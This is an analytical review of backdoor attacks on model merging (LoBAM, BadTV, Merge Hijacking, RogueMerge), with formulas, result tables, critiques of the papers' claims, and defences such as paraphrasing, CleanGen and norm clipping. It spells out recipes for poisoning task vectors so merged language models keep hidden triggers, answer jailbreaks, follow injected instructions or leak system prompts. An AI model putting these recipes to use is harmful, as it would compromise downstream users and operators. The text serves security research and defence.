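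*LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on image classifiers by attackers with little computing power. *BadTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers victims who may subtract a published task vector as well as add it. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan and colleagues, ACL 2025) applies the approach to language models. The table shows what each attacker knows.

| | LoBAM | BadTV | Merge Hijacking |
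|---|---|---|---|
| Own part | Full control of data and training, but can afford only low-rank adapters | Full control of data and training | Full control of data and training |
| Base model | Knows it, cannot change it | Knows it, cannot change it | Knows it, cannot change it |
| Other parts | Unknown, except for a few images of the target class when attacking someone else's task | Unknown | Unknown |
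| Merging method and coefficients | Unknown | Knows that the victim uses task arithmetic, but not the coefficient or whether the victim will add or subtract | Unknown |
| Router design and weights | No router | No router | No router |

### LoBAM: amplifying a cheap backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which is expensive when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular cheaper method. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

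$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so training adjusts only 16,000 numbers. People often publish only $A$ and $B$, as an adapter. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ gives a matrix of the same shape as $W_0$, so an assembler can merge the resulting model like any other.

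LoRA makes BadMerging much less effective. Yin and colleagues ran BadMerging on ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP encoder, and merged the poisoned model with five clean models. The on-task attack succeeded on 98.56% of triggered images with full fine-tuning, but on between 46.78% and 58.62% with LoRA, depending on the rank. The off-task attack's success rate fell from 98.27% to between 30.42% and 41.86%.

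They suspect that LoRA changes the weights too little. In the on-task experiment, the distance from the base model (the square root of the summed squared weight changes) was 129 after full fine-tuning and between 4 and 8 after LoRA. The honest contributors used full fine-tuning, so their changes were far larger than the attacker's.

LoBAM enlarges the attacker's change without further training. The attacker uses LoRA to train a poisoned model, with BadMerging's own training objective, and a clean model for the same task. The published model is

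$$\theta_{\text{upload}} = \theta_{\text{clean}} + a\,(\theta_{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_{\text{clean}})$$

where $a$ is the amplification factor. A factor of 1 gives back the poisoned model, and a larger one moves further in the same direction.

Yin and colleagues tested LoBAM on three sets of six image tasks. When the assembler used plain averaging, task arithmetic or TIES, LoBAM succeeded on 94.88% to 100% of triggered images across on-task and off-task attacks. BadMerging with LoRA never exceeded 65.70%. LoBAM was less successful against AdaMerging, which learns its coefficients, with rates between 71.43% and 89.92%. When the honest contributors also used LoRA, LoBAM reached at least 98.31% even under AdaMerging. This supports the explanation based on size, since the honest contributors' weight changes were no longer much larger than the poisoned one.

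The attack also worked on the smaller CLIP encoders, and it weakened only slightly as the number of merged models grew. With eight models, its success rate ranged from 92.37% to 98.94%.

To show that the subtraction matters, Yin and colleagues also tried multiplying all the weights of the poisoned model by a constant. The attack's success rate dropped below 1% once the constant exceeded 2. They conclude that amplifying everything fails because it doesn't single out the malicious weights. But their formula also multiplies the base model's weights, which would break almost any network. A fairer comparison would have amplified only the poisoned model's task vector.

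### What amplification costs

A larger change is easier to notice. Yin and colleagues measured each published model's distance from the base model. The distance was 61.82 for a benign, fully fine-tuned model and ranged from 34.59 to 158.45 for LoBAM's models, depending on the amplification factor. An attacker who amplifies moderately can therefore stay within the normal range, but an assembler who checks distances could catch the most heavily amplified models.

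This camouflage depends on how the other contributors fine-tune their models. If they all use LoRA, an honest model should be only a few units from the base, and even LoBAM's smallest distance of 34.59 would stand out. The attack works best in that setting, but it would also be easiest to detect there.

Yin and colleagues also plotted the weights of 60 honest and 20 poisoned models with t-SNE, a method for displaying high-dimensional data in a few dimensions, and the two groups overlapped. This is weak evidence of stealth, because reducing each layer to three dimensions can hide differences that a purpose-built detector would use. Neural Cleanse also failed to detect the backdoor in the merged models, which scored between 0.83 and 1.57, below its detection threshold of 2.

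The loss of accuracy is clearest in language models, where Yuan and colleagues tested LoBAM at two strengths. They merged a poisoned version of Llama-3-8B with two clean ones. With the weaker amplification, the attack succeeded at most 0.4% of the time after merging. The stronger amplification raised the success rate to 100% under every merging algorithm, but the contributed model then scored 0% on its own task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The stronger amplification had similar effects on Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, whose contributed models scored 17.8% and 0%.

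An assembler who tried such a model once would discard it. The compromise was better on Qwen-7B, where the weaker amplification left the contributed model at 69.2% accuracy and the backdoor still worked on about three quarters of triggered inputs after merging. The right strength evidently varies by model, and an attacker who can't see the merge has to guess it.

### BadTV: a task vector that the victim may subtract

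Users of task arithmetic can also subtract a task vector to make a model worse at that task, which is useful for removing an unwanted skill. They can also combine vectors by analogy. Someone with few sketches of lions can approximate a task vector for them by adding the vectors for sketches of dogs and photographs of lions, then subtracting the one for photographs of dogs.

Hsu and colleagues imagine a marketplace for task vectors, where people add a vector to a model's weights to give it a skill and subtract the same vector to remove the skill. A malicious publisher doesn't know whether a user will add or subtract the vector. An ordinary backdoor works only if the vector is added, because subtraction moves the weights in the opposite direction. For example, if the trigger starts working once a certain weight has risen by 0.2, adding 0.3 to that weight installs the backdoor, but subtracting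 0.3 moves it further from the threshold.

One vector therefore has to satisfy two opposing demands. Hsu and colleagues first tried training for both at once and then tried alternating between them, but the training loss did not come down in either case. They also trained one vector for addition and another for subtraction and averaged the two. Each was easy to train, but the average contained no working backdoor. The two vectors probably cancel out, because one that works when subtracted is roughly the negative of one that works when added.

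BadTV avoids the conflict by using two unrelated backdoors, with different triggers and usually different target classes. The attacker trains a task vector for each and publishes

$$\tau = \alpha_1 \tau_{\text{add}} - \alpha_2 \tau_{\text{sub}}$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights that the attacker chooses. A user who adds $\tau$ with coefficient $\lambda$ gets $\lambda\alpha_1\tau_{\text{add}}$, which installs the addition backdoor. For a user who subtracts it, the minus signs cancel, and $\lambda\alpha_2\tau_{\text{sub}}$ installs the subtraction backdoor.

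The two vectors must not cancel each other's effects. The attacker trains $\tau_{\text{add}}$ on clean and triggered images, so it also contains the advertised skill. The attacker trains $\tau_{\text{sub}}$ on triggered images only, so subtracting it removes little of that skill. Hsu and colleagues found that the two vectors affected the model's outputs almost independently, with a correlation of −0.0065. Giving both backdoors the same target class raised the correlation in most of their tests and made the attack less reliable.

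The attacker searches for the values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ that lose the least ordinary accuracy while keeping both backdoors above a chosen success rate over a range of possible coefficients. In the reported experiments both weights were above 1, so BadTV amplifies its backdoors as well as positioning them.

### How well BadTV works

Hsu and colleagues first applied a single poisoned vector to an otherwise unchanged CLIP model. With Blend, an older attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, adding the vector for German road signs gave 99.17% accuracy on clean images and a 100% attack success rate. Subtracting the vector, as a user would do to remove the skill, reduced accuracy to 4.01%, but 100% of triggered images still went to the target class.

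They report that nearly all success rates across five datasets and nine attack variants exceeded 98%. This somewhat overstates the results, since several rates were between 82% and 95%, and one attack failed almost completely on handwritten digits.

The subtraction results have a more serious weakness. On CIFAR10, which has ten equally common classes, several models had exactly 10.00% accuracy after subtraction and a 100% attack success rate. On CIFAR100, with a hundred classes, the corresponding accuracy was 1.00%. A model that assigns every image to the target class, with or without the trigger, would get these scores. This is plausible because $\tau_{\text{sub}}$ comes from training on images that all contain a trigger and have the same label, so the network can reach a low loss without learning to detect the trigger. In those cases, the perfect success rate doesn't demonstrate a hidden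 backdoor. It is also unclear how much harm an attacker does by misdirecting a classifier for a task the user has deliberately removed.

The addition results don't have this problem, because clean accuracy stays high. When the victim's model already contained one other task, the attack on road signs succeeded on 94.21% to 99.86% of triggered images across twenty combinations of backdoors and tasks. The success rate stayed above 92% after further fine-tuning of the merged model. In the analogy test, a poisoned vector for photographs of lions raised accuracy on lion sketches from 68.75% to 81.25%, with an attack success rate of 93.32%. The analogy formula adds the lion vector, so this also tested the addition backdoor.

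BadTV works with BadNets and other ordinary triggers, although backdoors using such triggers almost disappeared in BadMerging's experiments. The number of tasks explains much of the difference. BadTV's main tests combine the poisoned vector with at most one other task, whereas BadMerging's combine six models. When Hsu and colleagues put three unpoisoned tasks into the victim's model, the success rate with BadNets fell as low as 13.99%. With seven, the attack became much weaker in three of the four settings they plotted. It remained effective only in the setting with the lower of two coefficients and clearly different backdoors in the two halves.

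Hsu and colleagues reply that nobody would use the higher coefficient with so many tasks, because it ruins ordinary accuracy even when all the vectors are clean. That is reasonable, but the attack still depends on the victim's choices. Reducing the coefficient to 0.2 also weakened the attack considerably, although it lowered a clean model's accuracy to 73.15%.

BadTV also worked on five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, tested on text classification tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. At the highest share of poisoned training data, its success rates ranged from 93.2% to 99.9% under addition and from 92.5% to 99.5% under subtraction. The models only had to produce a label, so these experiments don't cover longer replies.

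BadTV assumes that the victim uses task arithmetic, which limits the attack. It isn't designed for TIES and similar methods because they don't support subtraction. Hsu and colleagues did test it on aTLAS, a form of task arithmetic with learned coefficients, and most success rates stayed above 70%.

The length of the poisoned vector does not reveal the poisoning, unlike that of a heavily amplified LoBAM model. The clean vector for road signs had a length of 328.95, and two poisoned ones had lengths of 327.25 and 328.96.

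### Merge Hijacking: four steps to a poisoned language model

Yuan and colleagues aim for a backdoor that makes a merged language model give the same output on every task whenever the input contains a rare trigger word.

The attacker first collects several public datasets unrelated to the expected merge. They train one model on the clean collection and another on a poisoned copy, then subtract the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's. Using several datasets helps separate the backdoor from any particular task. The finished attack succeeded on about 87% of triggered inputs with one dataset and on all of them with four.

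Next, the attacker randomly sets some entries of the difference to zero, with small entries more likely to be zeroed than large ones. The attacker then divides each surviving entry by its probability of survival, which keeps the average unchanged. For example, an entry of 0.10 with a 50% chance of survival becomes either 0 or 0.20, which still averages 0.10. Yuan and colleagues describe this step as removing noise. Without it, the success rate was only about 33%.

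In the third step, the attacker multiplies what remains by an amplification factor and adds the result to the base model. This is close to LoBAM's method, except that the attacker adds the amplified difference before teaching the base model the advertised skill.

Finally, the attacker fine-tunes this altered base model on the task they intend to advertise, again including some poisoned examples, so that the model learns the task and keeps the backdoor. When Yuan and colleagues skipped this step, the attack still succeeded every time, but the merged model became less accurate, falling from 84.6% to 72.2% on one honest contributor's task. Training after amplification may explain why Merge Hijacking avoids the severe damage that LoBAM did to language models.

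### Success rates and published models

Yuan and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B with four merging algorithms: task arithmetic, Model Breadcrumbs, DARE and DELLA. Model Breadcrumbs discards the largest and smallest weight changes. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest, and DELLA does the same but drops small changes more often. Each merge combined the poisoned model with two honest ones. The table gives the range of attack success rates over the three tasks, in percent.

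| Merging algorithm | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 91.8–92.6 | 89.2–90.2 | 89.2–90.2 |
| DARE | 94.0–94.6 | 95.8–96.4 | 93.2–93.6 |
| DELLA | 95.4–96.8 | 94.2–95.8 | 94.0–94.4 |

The figures for Model Breadcrumbs on Qwen and Mistral are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error. Even without them, the overall pattern is that task arithmetic leaves the backdoor intact, while the methods that discard some of the weight changes weaken it slightly.

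The attack changed ordinary accuracy little. In the Llama merge with task arithmetic, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.4% on the attacker's task and by at most one percentage point on the other two. The attack succeeded every time when Yuan and colleagues merged between two and six models. The success rate was low when the assembler gave the poisoned model a very small share of the merge, but a share of 0.2 was enough for a high one.

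Yuan and colleagues had trained the honest models in these experiments themselves. For a more realistic test, they merged a poisoned version of Llama 3.1-8B with two models published by others, NVIDIA's OpenMath2 and a second mathematics model. The attack succeeded on 81.2% of triggered inputs in the sentence comparison task and 76.8% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The merged model's accuracy on GSM8K was 75.2%, compared with 74.8% for a clean merge. In another test, they merged a poisoned mathematics model with a published coding model, and the attack succeeded on 97.4% of triggered mathematics problems and 93.0% of triggered programming problems.

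These results show that the attack can still work after merging with models the attacker had no part in, although the lower rates in the first merge suggest that the laboratory figures overstate its success. Success also depends on the type of output. It fell as Yuan and colleagues made the fixed output longer, and LoBAM and Merge Hijacking both did poorly when Zhang and colleagues re-tested them on generative tasks for the RogueMerge paper.

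### Paraphrasing and CleanGen

Yuan and colleagues tried two defences that work while the model is in use and don't alter its weights. One was to have GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase each input before it reached the merged model. Paraphrasing often removes the trigger, because it is an odd word that adds nothing to the sentence's meaning. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 38.4% and 45.0%, and accuracy fell by less than two points. The remaining attacks succeeded because the paraphrase kept the trigger. Paraphrasing was also slow, taking 288 minutes for 3,000 inputs.

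CleanGen checks the output instead. As the suspect model generates text, a second, trusted model estimates the probability of each token. If the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with the token the trusted model would generate. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on all three tasks, because a model without the backdoor assigns a very low probability to an unrelated fixed output.

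But CleanGen also reduced accuracy sharply, from 84.8% to 56.8% on the worst-affected task, hate speech detection. The trusted model had been fine-tuned to classify news articles, so its answers were probably poor substitutes for the legitimate ones CleanGen replaced. A trusted model better suited to the tasks might have reduced accuracy less.

CleanGen was much less effective when the backdoor made the model give the wrong label instead of an unrelated output. The attack's success rate fell only from about 96% to between 70.0% and 72.4%. A wrong label is still a normal answer, so the trusted model doesn't give it an especially low probability.

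For the fixed output used in Yuan and colleagues' main experiments, paraphrasing stopped more than half of the attacks with little loss of accuracy, and CleanGen stopped all of them with a large loss. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the defences fail to mitigate the attack effectively, which understates how well they worked for that output.

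## RogueMerge: training against simulated merges of language models

LoBAM, BadTV and Merge Hijacking all prepare a malicious weight change in advance and rely on its size or direction to keep the attack working after the merge. RogueMerge, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, simulates the merge during training. As in the earlier attacks, the attacker controls one part and can't see the rest of the merge. At each training step, the attacker scales the contributed task vector down as an assembler might, adds a disturbance in place of the other contributors' changes, and adjusts the task vector so that the attack works better on the result.

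RogueMerge also has wider aims than a backdoor. It covers three attacks that outsiders already try on finished language models with clever prompts. Jailbreaking gets a model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Prompt injection hides an instruction in the text a model is working on, so the model follows it instead of the user's request. System prompt extraction gets a model to reveal its operator's confidential instructions. The attacker's part makes the merged model more susceptible to such prompts, whoever sends them, and needs no trigger.

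### Why text is harder to control than a label

A small change in an image classifier's weights usually doesn't change the predicted label. A language model's reply is more easily changed, because each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token early on can alter all the rest.

Suppose that after a merge the model still picks each token the attacker wants with a probability of 0.99. A five-token reply then comes out as intended 95% of the time, but a 200-token reply only about 13%. Real errors aren't independent like this, but a small chance of error at each token still matters much more in a long output.

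Research on rounding supports the idea. Storing a model's numbers at a different precision slightly changes every calculation. Du and Khan (2026) ran six models in two 16-bit formats, always choosing the most probable token, and found that 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*). One changed token often altered the rest of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of one model's answers to mathematics problems differed between configurations in a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format.

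A merge changes the weights far more than rounding does. However, both studies count any change in wording, including changes that leave a harmful answer harmful. Du and Khan also found that a token changes mainly when the two most likely candidates have nearly equal probabilities, whereas a well-trained backdoor should make its output much more likely than the alternatives. Compounding errors therefore explain why long replies are fragile better than they explain why a backdoor with a short fixed output fails. The backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments produces only a short web address, and merging could stop it just by diluting the response to the trigger.

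### Training against the worst nearby merge

As in the analysis of BadMerging, the merged model's weights are $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_a \tau_a + \epsilon$, where $\tau_a$ is the attacker's task vector, $\lambda_a$ is its coefficient and $\epsilon$ now stands for everyone else's scaled task vectors. The attacker chooses only $\tau_a$, and does so by solving

$$\min_{\tau_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\lambda_a}\Big[\max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \delta} L(\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_a \tau_a + \epsilon)\Big]$$

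Here $L$ is the attack loss, which is small when the model gives the attacker's preferred replies to a set of example prompts. For a given coefficient, the inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging disturbance of length $\delta$ or less. The expectation averages this worst case over coefficients, which the attacker draws at random from the range that assemblers commonly use. The outer minimization finds the task vector that makes this average as low as possible.

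Finding the true worst disturbance to billions of weights at every step would take far too long. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the loss as a straight slope over the short distance $\delta$. If $\theta$ stands for the weights before the disturbance and $g$ is the gradient, which records how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, then

$$L(\theta + \epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + g \cdot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon^* = \delta\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

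because the product $g \cdot \epsilon$ is largest when the disturbance points the same way as the gradient. As an invented example, take two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and a maximum length of 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so the worst disturbance is (0.06, 0.08), and it raises the loss by about 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. The attacker then updates the task vector with this disturbance in place.

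Random disturbances would take less compute than worst-case ones, but they usually raise the loss very little. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any given direction. The low-rank adapters in this study have about 60 million weights, so a random disturbance would raise the loss only about 1/7,700 as much as the worst one of the same length. When Zhang and colleagues trained with random noise, system prompt extraction succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 78% for the worst-case method.

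This kind of training leads to a flat region of the loss, where moderate changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, had already used the idea to help honest contributors. A merge shifts a contributor's fine-tuned weights by an amount unknown to that contributor. Lee and colleagues treated this shift as a bounded disturbance during fine-tuning, and the resulting models lost less accuracy when merged.

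*MergePrint* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) had already used simulated merges to protect model owners. It trained a model to give a secret answer to a secret question, so that its owner could recognise it inside someone else's merged model. During training, it scaled the owner's task vector down to a fixed fraction and used the base model in place of the other models in the merge. The secret answer survived even when the owner's model made up just 10% of a merge. Scaling alone was enough for one exact question with one short answer, whereas RogueMerge has to preserve a behaviour across many prompts. SMOKE, by Chen and colleagues, also trains a single contributed model against worst-case simulated merges.

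RogueMerge's full objective also includes two losses for ordinary performance. One measures the contributed model on its advertised task, and the other measures the simulated merge on ordinary examples. The attacker therefore trains the contributed model to be useful both before and after merging.

### Prompts the attacker has never seen

An attacker who wants the merged model to answer harmful requests in general has only a limited set of examples. Training on those alone may teach the model to respond only to their particular wording. RogueMerge therefore adds a second worst case, over the prompts. The attacker considers every collection of prompts within a small distance $\rho$ of the examples and minimises the loss on the collection where it is highest. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the items in one collection must move to turn it into another.

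The exact problem is again too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with an approximation. In simplified form, the attack loss becomes

$$L + \rho\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert\big]$$

where $x$ is an example prompt converted into numbers, $\ell$ is the loss on that example, and the second term is the average steepness of the loss as the prompt changes. In plain terms, training penalises a task vector if slightly rewording a prompt would make the attack much less effective. The desired reply stays the same while the prompt varies.

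Zhang and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes more accurate as $\rho$ shrinks. The guarantee therefore covers only prompts close to the attacker's examples. Any evidence that the attack works on jailbreaks written in a completely different style has to come from the experiments.

### Results for the four attacks

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions, medical questions, coding and safety. The standard merge combined the first four. For jailbreaking, they added a fifth, the safety model, which had learned to refuse harmful requests. The attacker normally contributed the instruction-following model. The study covers more than 170 merged models and six merging algorithms: task arithmetic, TIES, DARE, DELLA, Model Breadcrumbs and AIM, which uses the models' internal activations to decide how to scale individual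 weight changes.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over task arithmetic, TIES, DELLA and AIM. The first figure in each pair is for new prompts from the same source as the attacker's examples. The second is for prompts from other sources, such as other contributors' tasks or jailbreaks collected from internet users. Plain fine-tuning means training the contributed model on the attack examples without simulating a merge.

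| Attack | Clean merge | Plain fine-tuning | Merge Hijacking | LoBAM | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22.5 / 51.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Prompt injection | 29.5 / 34.6 | 42.8 / 39.0 | 43.3 / 42.0 | 42.3 / 44.4 | 48.3 / 47.3 |
| Jailbreaking | 2.0 / 27.0 | 3.0 / 39.9 | 3.8 / 40.8 | 18.5 / 53.5 | 77.3 / 68.3 |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8 / 8.0 | 11.0 / 14.4 | 16.3 / 20.6 | 39.8 / 39.4 | 78.0 / 78.9 |

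The difference was largest for the backdoor. A backdoor from plain fine-tuning worked every time before merging and never afterwards, while RogueMerge's kept almost all of its effectiveness. RogueMerge also extracted system prompts about twice as often as LoBAM. With five attempts, it succeeded in 87% to 93.5% of cases, depending on the algorithm and the source of the prompts.

The abstract reports an increase in jailbreaking success from 20% to 80%, but this applies only to prompts like the attacker's own. On prompts from other sources, RogueMerge has the best result at 68.3%, but LoBAM reaches 53.5%, so the improvement is about 15 points instead of 60. Even a clean merge fails to refuse 27% of these prompts.

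However, LoBAM's contributed models would have been hard to pass off as useful. Zhang and colleagues express usefulness as a percentage of the base model's score. On instruction following, the base model scored 20.3 and a clean fine-tuned model scored 45.9, which is 226%. RogueMerge's contributed models reached 221% to 234%, but LoBAM's backdoor and jailbreaking models reached only about 71%, so they were worse at the advertised task than the base model.

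Adding a RogueMerge part improved the merged model. Under task arithmetic, the clean merge averaged 123% of the base model's score across the merged tasks, and the poisoned merges averaged 128% to 133%. Most of the gain came from the attacker's own task. In the backdoor test, instruction following rose from 29.7 to 36.3, while the other three scores changed by one point or less. Unlike the honest contributors, the attacker had trained their part to be useful after merging, so an assembler who compares parts by testing them in a merge would tend to prefer the poisoned one.

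RogueMerge improved prompt injection much less than it improved the other attacks. It beat the best older method by about five points on prompts similar to the attacker's and by about three on the others. Each test set had only 100 prompts, so differences of this size could be partly chance. With DELLA merging, Merge Hijacking beat RogueMerge by a point on prompts similar to the attacker's.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to Llama-3-8B's limited ability, since an injected instruction counts as successful only if the model carries it out correctly, and some injected instructions are mathematics problems. They point to the more capable Qwen-2.5-7B, where success rose to 57% and 56.5%. But a clean merge of Qwen models was also more vulnerable, at 34% and 43.5%. The attack added 23 and 13 points on Qwen, against 20 and 13 on Llama-3-8B under the same algorithm, so greater ability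 raised the baseline success rate more than the attack's effect. Plain fine-tuning also achieved most of the increase on Llama-3-8B, probably because instruction training already teaches something close to obeying an injected instruction.

The other attacks mostly transferred well to different base models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, jailbreaking reached 100% and 79.3%, and system prompt extraction reached nearly 100% on both kinds of prompt. The backdoor was weaker there, at 73% and 88.7%, but it worked on every triggered prompt on Granite 3.3-8B, a model from a different family.

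### Why Merge Hijacking scored zero

When Zhang and colleagues re-tested Merge Hijacking, its backdoor worked on every triggered prompt before merging and on none afterwards. Yuan and colleagues had reported success rates of 100% after merging with task arithmetic and over 90% with three other algorithms. Both teams used Llama-3-8B, but their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Original experiment | Re-test |
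|---|---|---|
| Models merged | Three | Four |
| Training examples per honest model | 500 | 20,000 |
| Tasks | Classification with short answers | Instructions, mathematics, multilingual and medical questions |
| Datasets used to isolate the backdoor | Four | One |
| Zeroing part of the weight difference | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Backdoor output | One word | Short web address |

The zeroing step is a plausible cause, since the original attack mostly failed without it. Using a single dataset weakened the attack much less, and merging more models did not weaken it at all. None of these changes alone explains a fall to zero, but together they might.

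The amount of honest training may matter more. Models trained on forty times as many examples have probably moved further from the base model, which would make the backdoor's change small by comparison. Longer training in Merge Hijacking's final step could also gradually undo the amplified change, while the poisoned examples in that step install an ordinary backdoor in its place. Such a model would score 100% before merging and fail afterwards, which matches the re-test.

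Longer replies are a less convincing explanation, because the original attack also worked on mathematics and programming problems, although its best results there came from merging only two models, with mathematics as the attacker's own task. The attack was also sensitive to its settings. When Yuan and colleagues weakened the amplification, success fell from 100% to 0% on one of the three classification tasks and stayed at 100% on the other two. Zhang and colleagues kept the older attacks' original settings and report that tuning them for each attack brought only marginal gains.

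The re-test shows that Merge Hijacking, as Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it, fails in larger and more heavily trained merges, but it doesn't overturn the original result. As in Yuan and colleagues' re-test of BadMerging, the testers were presenting a rival attack. Running Merge Hijacking's complete procedure on RogueMerge's set of models would show which difference between the two studies caused the failure.

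### What each component contributes

Zhang and colleagues added the two worst cases one at a time to separate their effects. The figures are success rates under task arithmetic, again for prompts like the attacker's and prompts from other sources.

| Training | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4 / 41.7 | 10 / 13.5 |
| With simulated merges | 42 / 61 | 63 / 71.5 |
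| With simulated merges and the distributional term | 76 / 67.7 | 78 / 78 |

Simulated merges account for most of the improvement in system prompt extraction. In jailbreaking, the distributional term added 34 points on prompts like the attacker's but fewer than seven on prompts from other sources, as expected of a method that covers only nearby prompts. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased the test requests, the term added 27 points for questions and 20 for role-play. It therefore helps more with new framings of familiar requests than with jailbreaks from a different source.

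The form of the simulation also affects how well the attack works. When Zhang and colleagues replaced theirs with the method of Lee and colleagues or with a related one called adversarial weight perturbation, overall jailbreaking success fell by 38.3% and 30.3%, respectively. Both alternatives disturb the contributed model at full strength, whereas RogueMerge first scales down the task vector, so it trains on something closer to the merged model an assembler will produce.

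### Larger merges and different checkpoints

The jailbreak success rate fell as more models were merged, from 88% to 63.8% with five tasks. Zhang and colleagues call this graceful degradation, and 63.8% is still high for an attack on safety. But the decline is steep for so few models, and five was the largest number they tested. Changing the tasks in the merge or the task the attacker advertised had little effect.

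RogueMerge also worked in tests with attacker's coefficients between 0.25 and 0.4, though with somewhat lower success at the lower end. BadMerging was designed for a much wider range. Zhang and colleagues argue that assemblers rarely use a coefficient as small as 0.1, because the part would then contribute too little to its own task.

An attacker may also be wrong about the base model. People often continue the general training of a public model and publish the result under a similar name, and a victim may build on one of these later checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker's part on the original Llama-3-8B and the honest parts on AstroLLaMA-3-8B, a version with further training. Backdoor success fell from 99.3% to 84.3%, while jailbreaking success barely changed, from 69.8% to 71.5%. The backdoor depends on a more precise response, which would explain why the mismatch affected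 it more. The test covered only one pair of related checkpoints, and a version that differed more from the original could give a different result.

All these merges combine models of the same architecture. The programme committee that accepted the paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that nobody yet knows whether such attacks work on merges of models with different architectures.

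### How far honest task vectors stay out of the way

The method assumes that the other contributors' changes barely disturb the attack. Combined, these changes may be much larger than the limit $\delta$, but Zhang and colleagues argue that only the component along the directions that affect the attack matters, and that this component is small. In their measurements, the cosine similarity between attack vectors and honest contributors' task vectors averaged −0.01 for the backdoor and 0.006 for jailbreaking.

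As with BadMerging, such low figures don't rule out interference. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet each changes both weights.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for this kind of overlap in five Llama and Qwen models by comparing the main directions in which different kinds of training change the weights, rather than whole task vectors. Useful, harmful and safety training all shared more of these directions than chance would predict. In models that had already had alignment training, harmful training overlapped most with training on mathematics. When they fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and then removed the supposed safety directions from the resulting weight change, harmfulness and mathematical ability declined together. They found no part of the weights that dealt only with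 safety.

RogueMerge's results also show some interference. Zhang and colleagues kept the attacker's coefficient fixed and raised those of the honest task vectors. Between the lowest and highest ranges of these coefficients, backdoor success fell from 99.3% to 85.5%, and jailbreaking success fell from 74% to 65.8%. Since only the honest contributions changed, they must have weakened the attack. This moderate effect supports a looser version of the assumption, in which honest task vectors disturb the attack but, in these merges, not enough to defeat it.

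Unlike a mathematics vector, a dedicated safety vector works directly against jailbreaking. As a simplified example, suppose the attacker's vector raises a model's tendency to answer harmful requests by 1.0 and the safety vector lowers it by 0.6. If each is merged with a coefficient of 0.3, the tendency still rises by 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12. A mathematics vector that changes the tendency by only 0.01 would barely affect this result.

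Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety vectors can exceed the limit they set. They argue that training against a small worst case still helps against a larger one, as it does in other adversarial training. Their main jailbreaking test supports this, since the merge included the safety model and the attack still succeeded on 69.8% of all prompts under task arithmetic. But when they raised the honest coefficients, they kept the safety model's coefficient fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work if an assembler gave the safety model more weight.

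### Clipping, retraining and inspection

Norm clipping, a defence from federated learning, limits how long any contributor's task vector can be. If a vector exceeds the limit $C$, the assembler shrinks it without changing its direction:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \tau \rVert}\right)$$

The table shows the attack success rate in percent over all prompts, with the merged model's average usefulness relative to the base model in brackets. The clean merge without clipping had a relative usefulness of 123%.

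| Clipping | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 (132%) | 49.0 (133%) | 69.8 (128%) | 78.0 (129%) |
| Mild | 80.0 (130%) | 45.3 (128%) | 46.5 (117%) | 67.7 (126%) |
| Moderate | 40.5 (123%) | 44.0 (128%) | 40.3 (115%) | 68.3 (126%) |
| Strict | 0 (112%) | 36.7 (121%) | 29.5 (114%) | 66.0 (112%) |

Moderate clipping of the backdoored merge cut the backdoor's success by more than half and left usefulness at 123%, the same as the clean merge. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of usefulness prohibitive, which is fair for strict clipping. With moderate clipping, the loss looks large only when compared with the backdoored merge's unusually high score before clipping.

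A clean merge already followed about 34% of injected instructions. Relative to that baseline, strict clipping removed most of the prompt injection success that the attack had added, although they also describe prompt injection as largely unaffected. Usefulness was only two points below the clean merge's. Clipping did little against system prompt extraction. Against jailbreaking, it involved a real trade-off, because attack success fell substantially but usefulness dropped below the clean merge's.

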